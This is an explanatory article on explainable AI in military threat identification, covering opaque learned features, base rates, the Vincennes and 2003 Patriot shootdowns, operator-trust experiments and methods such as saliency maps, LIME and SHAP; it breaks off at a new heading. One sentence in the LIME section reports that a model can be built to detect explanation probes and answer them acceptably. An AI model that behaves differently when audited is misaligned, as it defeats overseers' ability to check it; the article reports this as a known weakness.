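# Explaining machine-learning outputs to human operators, and why unexplained threat identifications limit what people can do

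## Why a learned model's output does not come with its reasons

Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that tries to give people usable information about the outputs of machine-learning systems, which are software that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following handwritten rules. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and network-security teams use such systems for threat identification, which means deciding whether a detected object, person or event is hostile. The system outputs a label, usually with a score. The operator is the person who must accept, reject or act on that label while the system is in use. A system is opaque when people cannot tell why it produced an output. An explanation is information that tells a person why, or when the system is likely to be wrong.

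An operator at an air-defence console may see a contact marked "hostile, 0.95". The display does not show what evidence produced the label, which could be the contact's speed, its radio silence or a quirk of the sensor. It also does not show whether "airliner off course" came a close second, whether the system has a category for airliners at all, or whether the system does badly in conditions such as heavy rain or over mountains. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), which describes a programme at the Pentagon's advanced research agency, illustrates the same gap with a diagram. In it, a system outputs "This is a cat (p = 0.93)", and the user still has to ask, among other things, why the answer was not something else, when the system fails and when to trust it.

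### What training leaves behind

A classifier is a function that takes measurements of an object and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Suppose developers want one that sorts radar tracks into hostile, friendly and civilian. They collect old tracks whose identity they know and attach the right label to each. Then they set up a neural network, which is a stack of layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple bend to the sum, for instance by replacing negative sums with zero. The result goes on to units in the next layer. The last layer yields one raw number *z* per label, and a standard formula turns these into fractions that add up to one:

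p(label) = exp(z of that label) / sum of exp(z) over all labels

The 0.95 on the console is one of these fractions.

The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. For each training track, the software computes a loss, L = −log p(correct label), which is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a fraction near one and grows as that fraction shrinks. The software then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. When the network does well enough on tracks that the developers kept out of training, they freeze the weights and put the system into service.

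This procedure adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss, and no term in the loss rewards a weight for representing something a person could name. The finished network can be inspected in the sense that anyone with the file can redo the arithmetic that led to 0.95. In Nautilus in 2016, Aaron Bornstein gave the example of AlexNet, which sorts photographs using over 60 million weights. Reading them aloud at one per second would take nearly two years. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Bornstein that anyone claiming to understand the network would need some understanding of those 60 million numbers.

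The features of a network, which are the intermediate quantities it computes, come out of training without names, and this is a greater obstacle to explanation than the network's size. MIT News reported in 2015 that researchers had trained a network to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and conference rooms, and had found units inside it that responded to objects, such as the bed in the bedroom or the table and chairs in the conference room. Identifying what the units responded to took separate work. In the method that Robohub's *Peering into neural networks* describes, MIT researchers recorded how strongly each unit fired for many images, picked the ten images with the strongest response, and paid online workers to write down what those ten had in common. The names therefore came from people after training, and they are guesses about what each unit does on all the other images.

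A feature also need not be confined to one unit. Training can spread "does not answer radio calls" over hundreds of units, each of which also contributes to other features, because the loss is the same either way. An engineer looking for the unit that handles radio silence may find fifty that each respond to it weakly.

Interactions between inputs also make it hard to say how much each one contributed to a score. Suppose a network gives a high hostile score only to tracks that are both fast and silent. A fast airliner that answers its radio scores low, and so does a slow, silent glider. If a fast, silent track scores 0.95, removing either the speed or the silence makes the score collapse. Each therefore seems to account for all of it, and the shares add up to 200%. A person can state the rule when there are two inputs, but a real network has thousands. In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning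 Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, the researcher John Tsotsos pointed out that by the top layer everything connects to everything, so any feature anywhere in a picture can interfere with any output.

### Models a person can read

Some learned models avoid this problem because they are interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow the calculation directly. The usual example is a short decision tree, which might label a track based on whether it is faster than 400 knots, whether it answers on the radio, and whether it is inside a civil airway. The path through the tree is the reason for the label.

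The best-known argument for readable models comes from medicine. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat the others as outpatients. As Nautilus retells the case, which the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana and colleagues had published, the team tried neural networks and software that produced readable rules. The neural networks were right more often. But one of the readable rules was to send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, which is dangerous. The pattern in the records was real, because the hospital sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so good that they rarely got worse. Caruana's group concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, where nobody would have seen it. This is an inference, but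 a strong one, because all the models learned from the same patients.

The readable rule helped because a doctor read it and knew enough about asthma to see that it was wrong. An operator without independent knowledge of asthma, or of aircraft, could follow every step of a decision tree and still not notice a wrong one. Developers also commonly build the accurate, opaque model anyway and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.

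### Secrecy, lack of training, and the mathematics

In her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest cause of opacity. A company treats its model as a trade secret, or a government classifies it, so outsiders cannot inspect it. The owner could end this kind of opacity by opening the files to someone with a clearance or a contract.

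Lack of technical training is another reason people can find a model's output hard to understand. Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, told Nautilus that he could not explain a model to a large insurance company because the people there had no background in machine learning. Courses would help, up to a point.

Malioutov's model was a neural network, and the mathematics itself was an obstacle to explaining its output. Bornstein remarks that the insurer might have been no better off with machine-learning experts on staff. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch of scale and style, because the software optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once while people reason with a few named concepts at a time. Disclosure and education do not remove this mismatch. Malioutov eventually offered the insurer a second, rule-based model, which it accepted even though the model was less accurate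 and every percentage point of accuracy mattered to the business.

A military operator can easily face a classified model, a few days of instruction, and a network that its own developers cannot read, all at once. More recent research has not removed the mathematical difficulty of reading such a network. The abstract of *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) says of artificial intelligence in general that "we hardly understand how it works".

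### The cat and the curtains

Two examples from the 2010s recur often in writing on this subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), a briefing for members of the US Congress, uses both. They are good examples, but the retellings have come to differ from the originals.

In the first example, according to the briefing, Google built a system that was impressive at spotting cats on YouTube, but none of its developers could determine which traits of a cat it was using. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes the original work, which became famous in the press in 2012. The researchers took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 machines for three days. The frames had no labels, and the network was trained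 only to compress and reconstruct each picture, not to detect cats. A penalty kept most units inactive most of the time.

The researchers found the cat-face unit by searching for it after training. They ran labelled test pictures through the network and checked how well a simple threshold on each unit's response separated cat faces from other things. The best unit classified about 75% of the pictures correctly. This was a striking scientific result, but the unit was still a rather poor cat detector, since 64.8% of the pictures showed no cat and a rule that always answered "no" would have scored 64.8%.

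The developers had some idea what the unit was responding to. Le and colleagues collected the test pictures that activated it most strongly and computed an artificial input to maximise its response, which looks like a cat's face. They did not have a list of traits, such as ears and whiskers, with a weight for each, or a way to tell why a particular picture had crossed the threshold. Computed images also need to be interpreted with some caution. Nautilus reports that Yosinski used a similar method on AlexNet and got ghostly but recognisable objects only when he restricted the search to images with the statistics of real photographs. Without that restriction, the image that a unit responded to most was often pure static.

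The curtain example shows a different failure. In the Congressional Research Service's version, a program designed to identify curtains looked first for a bed, because most of the training pictures with curtains were of bedrooms. In the Service's source, Bornstein's article in Nautilus, the program is instead a network that answers all sorts of questions about pictures. When asked whether a room had drapes on its window, it focused on the bottom of the image and looked no further if it found a bed. Dhruv Batra, who led the group, described what such machines pick up as "facts about the dataset."

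Bornstein also wrote that the network answered about as accurately as the best humans, but the published study does not support this. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) examined networks that answered 58.9% and 62.1% of questions correctly, while people who saw the original images answered 80% correctly. The paper relies more on averages than on the example of the bed. These networks compute an attention map, a set of weights over the regions of the image, as they work out an answer. To get human maps for comparison, the researchers showed people a blurred picture and a question and had them sharpen the parts that someone would need to see to answer it. They then ranked the regions in each map and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.62 between two people's maps and 0.26 between the best network's map and a person's. A generic model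 of where people's eyes land, which did not use the question, scored higher than the network, at 0.50, though mostly because both it and the human maps favour the centre of the picture. On pictures where the human maps did not favour the centre, the best network scored 0.11 and the generic model −0.06.

The networks were often right while relying on the wrong part of the picture, and their accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this. A bed is a good clue that a picture contains curtains, as long as the pictures come from the same kind of collection. Similarly, a vehicle classifier that learned "launcher" from photographs taken mostly in desert might partly be detecting desert, and it would still pass every test on desert photographs.

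In 1996 Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had software design a circuit to tell two audio tones apart by trying thousands of arrangements of components. The winning circuit worked almost perfectly, but it needed several components that were not connected to the rest. According to Nautilus, Thompson took it apart and found that it used faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts. It failed completely with another batch of components or at a different room temperature. A user could not have learned from its test results that it depended on temperature.

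A high confidence score does not guarantee that a label is correct. The Congressional Research Service describes an experiment in which researchers took a photograph of a panda that a system had labelled correctly and added a distortion invisible to the human eye. The system then labelled the image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

### What a flag is worth

Even a classifier that learned the right features can produce mostly wrong flags. Suppose 1,000 tracks cross an operator's screen and 10 of them are hostile. The system flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the others.

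| | Flagged hostile | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Not hostile | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

(The half counts are averages over many such sets of a thousand tracks.) Of 59 flags, 9.5 are right, which is 16%. If the developers had tested the same system on 500 hostile and 500 harmless tracks, they would have counted 475 true flags and 25 false ones, and could have truthfully reported that a flag is right 95% of the time. The two results differ because the base rate, the share of hostile tracks among all tracks, is different, so a score that is accurate on the test collection is too high in real use. Developers can rescale the score if they know the real base rate, but at the start of a conflict they may have little idea of it.

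An accurate statement of what triggered a flag can be useless for deciding whether to believe it. Suppose each flag comes with the reason "fast, low, and heading for the ship". If those are the properties that make the system raise a flag, the 49.5 false flags have them too, and an operator who reads the reason should still put the chance of a real threat at 16%.

A reason helps when it appears more often with true flags than with false ones. Suppose the system also shows which radar emission it matched, and the operator sees a good match in 80% of true flags and 10% of false flags (invented figures). If there are 9.5 true flags for every 49.5 false ones, 7.6 of the true flags and 4.95 of the false ones show a good match, so a flag with a good match is right 61% of the time. Seeing a good match multiplies the odds that the flag is true by 80/10, or eight. If the match looked good in 80% of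 both groups, the odds would not change.

The flags without a good match are right only 4% of the time. An operator who dismisses all of them removes 44.55 false alarms but also lets 1.9 hostile tracks through. Whether dismissing them is worthwhile depends on what those hostile tracks can do.

### Too much trust and too little

Overreliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The table shows how an operator who gets only a bare label can make either mistake without being careless. All 59 flags look alike apart from their scores. An operator who accepts every flag catches 9.5 hostile tracks and treats 49.5 harmless ones as enemies. An operator who has learned from experience that five flags in six are false may start to dismiss them all, and will be right 84% of the time but miss the 9.5 hostile tracks.

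Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system's output over other available evidence, is one cause of overreliance. An operator shows automation bias by accepting the label "hostile, 0.95" when a filed flight plan and a radio reply both fit an airliner. An operator who has only the label and makes an error by following it has also overrelied on the system, but this isn't automation bias because there was no other evidence to neglect.

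The Congressional Research Service attributes two dangers to opacity, too much confidence in a system and too little. The analysts it cites worry more about too little confidence. Dawn Meyerriecks, then a deputy director of the CIA, said in 2017, "Until AI can show me its homework, it's not a decision quality product." These are the judgements of experienced people, but the briefing cites no experiment to support them, so they do not settle which error is more common in practice. An explanation that only makes operators more willing to accept flags will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. At this base rate, for every extra true flag operators accept, they will also accept about five false ones.

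### Who is asking

People want different things from an explanation, depending on their role. Scientific American describes Dean Pomerleau riding in a Humvee steered by a neural network he had trained. At a bridge, the Humvee suddenly swerved, and he grabbed the wheel just in time. The only explanation that would have helped him as an operator was a warning, a few seconds earlier, that the network handled bridges poorly. Back in the laboratory, he was a developer, and he began examining the inside of the network to find out where it had gone wrong.

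An operator has to decide whether to rely on the output in front of them. Gunning and Aha describe an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity for further study and often raises false alarms, and who must decide which items to report and which to pursue. The analyst can learn before a shift where the system tends to fail, and DARPA's definition of explainable AI accordingly covers a system's strengths, weaknesses and future behaviour as well as its rationale. The analyst also needs information about the particular flag, which has to arrive with it and be short enough to read in the time available.

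Developers care about patterns across many cases because they can fix those patterns. A developer who learns that the model recognizes curtains by the bed can collect pictures of curtains in kitchens and offices. Until then, an operator can use the same finding only as a rule of thumb to distrust the system outside bedrooms. Developers also discovered the asthma rule; a doctor who saw one low-risk score for one patient would have had no reason to suspect it.

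After an event such as a strike on the wrong vehicle, an investigator has to establish what happened and who could have known. This requires records of which version of the model was running, what the sensors delivered, what the screen showed, and what the operator did next. The Congressional Research Service notes that military testers already lack an audit trail for certifying that a system meets its standards, and an investigator would lack one for the same reason. An investigator can spend weeks on a single output but needs an accurate explanation of it, because a plausible but false account of the model's calculation could clear or blame the wrong person.

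## Automated threat identification before machine learning, 1988 to 2011

Armed forces automated parts of threat identification long before they had learned classifiers. Engineers wrote the rules by hand and could look up why an output had appeared, but operators still misjudged the outputs in 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet. Neither Patriot nor the cruiser's Aegis system used machine learning, so these cases cannot show what happens when a system's own developers cannot tell why it produced an output.

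### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the plane, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes, which held the radar tracks and many of the operators' button presses.

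Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and weapons. It tracked the airliner accurately but did not identify the type of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do that. An operator following a standing order about flights out of Iran gave the track its first label, "unknown, assumed enemy".

The second label, "F-14", came from a transponder reply. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship or battery sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The airliner answered throughout in Mode III, which any aircraft can use, with the code the control tower had assigned. But about three minutes into the flight, the sailor supervising identification saw a Mode II reply on a separate indicator, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner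 as it left the runway, but the indicator's listening window did not move with the selected track, so it stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, and that atmospheric conditions that day could have carried it to the ship.

The report of an F-14 spread over the internal voice circuits. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it. There were reasons to doubt that it was an airliner. It was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure and a few miles off the centre of its air corridor, and it did not answer repeated radio warnings.

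In the last half minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. The large screens that Rogers was watching could not display altitude, and Rogers relied on an air-warfare adviser beside him, who had the correct figure on a console and did not check it. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The message that *Vincennes* sent after the engagement differs from the ship's own tapes on every point that mattered:

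| | Ship's tapes, around missile launch | Ship's message afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III only | Mode II code linked to F-14s, plus Mode III |
| Altitude | above 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | about 385 knots | 445 knots |

One controller's memory of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

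Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. For most of that time Rogers was directing the gun battle, with one of his two main guns jammed and the ship turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks.

Fogarty found no negligence. He thought that stress had played a major role, along with "scenario fulfillment", in which people who were already sure the plane was an F-14 unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. Crist thought the false altitude may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it would have settled the issue. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into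 it.

When parts of the inquiry leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that it blamed the operators. But Fogarty also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF window follow the selected track. *Machine Failing* (2024) counted the shootdown and the Patriot cases among accidents to which flaws in buying and developing military software had contributed.

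This is weak evidence about opacity, because Aegis had not produced a conclusion that needed explaining, and the crew's consoles showed the facts that would have contradicted them. On USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, a sailor tracking the same aircraft judged it to be a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. A second sailor recalled that they had told the officer on watch, who did not remember hearing it.

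The IFF indicator is the exception because it displayed a code without its provenance, the record of which sensors, data and processing steps produced a result. If the indicator had shown that the code came from the area of the runway, which was by then more than ten miles behind the airliner, the supervisor would have had a reason to doubt it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unlike Aegis, the US Army's Patriot air- and missile-defence system classified what it tracked. Its control station displayed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot was used mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

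Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. With about one minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, explains that Patriot's software compared a track's flight profile and other characteristics, including a missing IFF reply, with programmed criteria. The programmers had based these criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

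The inquiry also found that the Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the aircrew may have had no warning of it. The battery could query in the encrypted Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

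The Army taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. The RAF investigators believed that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that it had trained Patriot's tactical control officers mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had atrophied.

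US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower account of the same event. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules. The RAF inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

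On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command found that soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary did not explain the misidentification. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings. Because the public account gives so little detail, this case supports fewer conclusions than the Tornado's.

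The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and found three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The coalition's air-defence systems shared so little data that "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone". The Army had also set up Patriot to work largely automatically, with operators who trusted the software. This setup suited heavy missile attacks, but those never came. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

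Those figures are a real example of the base-rate problem. Two aircraft out of 41,000 flights is a low rate, about one in 20,000. But because there were only nine real missiles to engage, those two friendly aircraft made up 18% of the eleven targets that Patriot hit or tried to hit. A crew looking at a missile symbol needed the second figure, and nobody could have calculated it before the war.

The board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. Giving operators a veto does not achieve much by itself. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, who wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

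The Tornado case bears more directly on opacity than *Vincennes* does. The crew had to act on a symbol, but only people who knew the software knew how loose the criteria behind it were. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that the soldiers were in no position to question the sensor output. In Burrell's terms, this was opacity from lack of training, and perhaps from secrecy, because the rules were readable.

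A display that listed the reasons for the label might still not have saved the Tornado. The list would have read something like "closing, descending, no IFF reply", all of it true. It would have been more useful for the Patriot crew to know that the criteria were not specific to Iraqi weapons, or that a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder would look the same when landing.

### Telling people why an aid makes mistakes

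Investigators cannot rerun an accident with a better-informed crew, but *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three experiments that tested something similar. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and judged whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether it had detected a soldier in each slide.

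The students initially assumed that the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was good. This can lead to underreliance, because people notice obvious errors and generalise from them.

The researchers then told some students why the aid might err. The aid looked for shapes that people often take, and something else, such as the shading from a tree, could have a similar shape. These students trusted the aid more and relied on it more. That helped when the aid was good, but it also happened when the aid was not good enough to justify it.

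The explanation was accurate, so the unwarranted trust did not come from deception. Students learned from it what kind of mistake to expect but not how often, and trees could cause errors in both a good aid and a poor one. The explanation may have led students to excuse errors they should have counted as evidence against the aid. The experiments show that a true explanation can increase overreliance, though the size of the effect may not carry over to a missile crew, because the participants were students looking at slides with no lives at stake.

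### Telling people how often it is right

A different approach is to tell the operator the aid's reliability as a number. Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) tried this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, with an aid that lets an individual soldier query a target's transponder. If the transponder replies, the target is a friend. If it does not, the aid reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken or missing. The Patriot crew faced the same ambiguity when the Tornado did not reply.

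Twenty-four participants identified targets in a simulation, without the aid and with it at different levels of reliability. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was. They measured reliance through response bias, which is how readily a person calls a target hostile when the visual evidence is unclear.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, gives the bias that a participant should adopt. Leave civilians aside and suppose that the two possible errors are equally bad. The best policy after an "unknown" is to call the target hostile when

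P(what you see | hostile) / P(what you see | friend) > P(friend | unknown) / P(hostile | unknown)

If half of all "unknown" targets are hostile, the threshold on the right-hand side is 1, and the soldier should go with whichever identity fits the view better. If 80% are hostile, the threshold falls to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and much weaker visual evidence is enough to justify firing. If shooting a friend is also four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the threshold rises back to 1. A soldier who does not know the reliability has to guess the threshold.

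When the aid's reliability changed, participants who knew its reliability shifted their bias more appropriately than those who did not. This was not simply because they calculated how much to rely on the aid. Participants' reliance on it was not correlated with how reliable they believed it to be, but their trust in it was correlated with both. Wang and colleagues concluded that designers and trainers should make soldiers aware of a system's reliability.

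An operator can use a stated reliability figure to estimate how likely any flag of a given kind is to be correct, then use a reason, such as a good radar match, to adjust that estimate for a particular flag. The tree explanation provided neither a reliability figure nor a verdict on the slide the student was viewing, which may be why it raised trust in both good and bad aids.

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the system's reliability and knows it exactly. Outside the simulation, a reliability figure measured in one set of conditions may not hold in others, as with a classifier's test results. For example, a figure for Patriot from exercises with many incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft would have badly misled a crew in Kuwait.

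By 2011 the inquiries and experiments had converged on better displays, more realistic training, and telling operators how reliable the system is. Fogarty had asked for exercises with simulated airliners among the hostile targets, and the Defense Science Board had asked for displays and training that would let operators overrule Patriot. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) tested ways of showing the system's reliability on the combat identification display itself, so that soldiers would not have to remember it. None of these proposals required a system to show why it had made a particular identification, although for Aegis and Patriot an engineer could have found the reasons in the code.

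## Methods that explain a model after the fact, and the tests they faced, 2012 to 2026

Neural networks spread quickly after AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012, but they contain no handwritten rules that an engineer could look up. Researchers, some funded by DARPA, therefore developed post-hoc explanation methods. Most of these methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. An attribution is useful only if it is at least somewhat faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computed.

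### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture, laid over the input image, that marks the pixels a score depended on. It addresses the operator's question "which part of this image led to the label?" As *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) recounts, simple maps of this kind date from 2013. They use the same calculus as training, applied to pixels instead of weights. For each pixel, the software computes how much the score F for a label would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

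saliency of a pixel = |∂F / ∂(pixel)|

The resulting maps are often speckled, and they can miss pixels that matter. Suppose a network's score for "tank" is so close to the maximum that dimming the gun barrel slightly barely changes it. The barrel's saliency is then close to zero, even if painting it out would change the label. Integrated Gradients addresses this by changing a blank image into the real one in small steps and adding up the gradients along the way. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

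Grad-CAM works with a late layer of the network instead of with the pixels. In an image network, that layer holds many coarse grids, and each grid records where in the picture some learned feature was present. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the label's score reacts to each grid, averaged over the grid's cells, and uses the result as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

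map = max(0, sum over k of α(k) · A(k))

Here A(k) is a grid and α(k) is its weight. The software stretches the map to the size of the picture and displays it as a patch of colour. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to several networks whose last grid has 7 × 7 cells for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Each cell therefore covers 32 × 32 pixels, an area that could contain a whole vehicle in an aerial photograph.

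A saliency map also doesn't identify which feature the network used. If the map highlights a truck, the network may have responded to the truck's shape, shadow or paint.

### A simple model fitted nearby

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, explains one output by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of that output. For a radar track with a score of 0.95, the software makes thousands of altered copies of the track, with different speeds, altitudes and so on. It runs the model on every copy and then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original:

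score ≈ b0 + b1 · speed + b2 · altitude + b3 · (transponder off)

The numbers b1, b2 and b3 are the explanation. They show which measurements would move the score for a track like this one. For pictures, LIME switches patches of the image on and off. It runs the model without reading its weights, so a buyer can apply it to a model whose internals the supplier keeps secret.

The copies are random, so a second run can give a different explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) used 5,000 altered copies for each LIME explanation and still had to measure how much the results varied by chance. LIME also changes each input independently, so some copies describe things that do not exist, such as a hovering helicopter with a speed of 600 knots. The same paper cites research showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that detects such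 artificial inputs and gives acceptable outputs for them, which makes the explanation look acceptable too.

### Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, takes its mathematics from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the inputs as players and the model's score as the winnings, and so answers the question "how much did each input contribute to this score?" The share of input i is

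φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S are available. The second bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins S. The first bracket is a weight. It ensures that every order in which the inputs could arrive counts equally.

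Take a model with two inputs and these threat scores:

| Available inputs | Threat score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Transponder off | 0.30 |
| Heading inbound | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Two inputs can arrive in two orders, so each weight is one half. The transponder adds 0.20 if it arrives first (0.30 − 0.10) and 0.60 if it arrives second (0.80 − 0.20). The heading adds 0.10 if it arrives first (0.20 − 0.10) and 0.50 if it arrives second (0.80 − 0.30).

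φ(transponder) = ½ · 0.20 + ½ · 0.60 = 0.40

φ(heading) = ½ · 0.10 + ½ · 0.50 = 0.30

The two attributions add up to 0.70, exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. This property, called completeness, prevents shares from adding up to 200%.

However, the attributions do not show that this model reacts mainly to the combination. Alone, the transponder raises the score by 0.20 and the heading raises it by 0.10. The other 0.40 of the rise appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it evenly between them. A different model with scores of 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.80 has the same attributions, 0.40 and 0.30, but no combination effect, because each input adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

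Suppose a friendly pilot reports a broken transponder, and the operator decides to disregard that evidence. The operator could easily subtract the transponder's 0.40 from 0.80 and assume the score is now 0.40 for both models. That is correct for the second model, but the first model's score without the transponder is 0.20.

The exact calculation needs a score for every possible set of inputs. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so a common version, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of sets and estimates the shares by fitting a weighted formula, much as LIME does. It fills in missing inputs with values from a background collection of other cases. Like LIME, it can therefore produce combinations that never occur, and the result depends on which cases are in the collection.

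### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the label, such as "with a transponder reply, this track would be labelled civilian". The software searches the inputs that receive a different label for the one closest to the real input.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, built counterfactuals into a system that detects attacks on drone networks. Their search tries only values that occur in real traffic, and the display shows when the search finds no valid change. They treat the result as evidence about the alert, not as advice about what to do. An air-defence operator could use counterfactuals in the same way. The operator cannot switch on an aircraft's transponder, but if the label depends on the missing reply, the operator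 could ask whether the transponder might be broken.

Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne writes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that a counterfactual lets a person ask why another option was not the answer but does not provide reasons why that option might be right. An operator who suspects that the contact is an airliner learns which reading kept the model from choosing that label, but not whether the flight path fits an airliner's.

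Explanation by example displays the training examples most similar to a new input, with their labels. The software finds them by comparing the network's internal numbers for the new input with those for the training examples. If the closest friendly track looks nothing like the one on the screen, the developers may have had no such case to train on. The weakness is that the network's own features determine what counts as similar, and the display does not name them, so two pictures of launchers may be matched because both show sand. A related method looks for influential examples, the training cases whose removal would have changed the output most.

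### Scrambling the network

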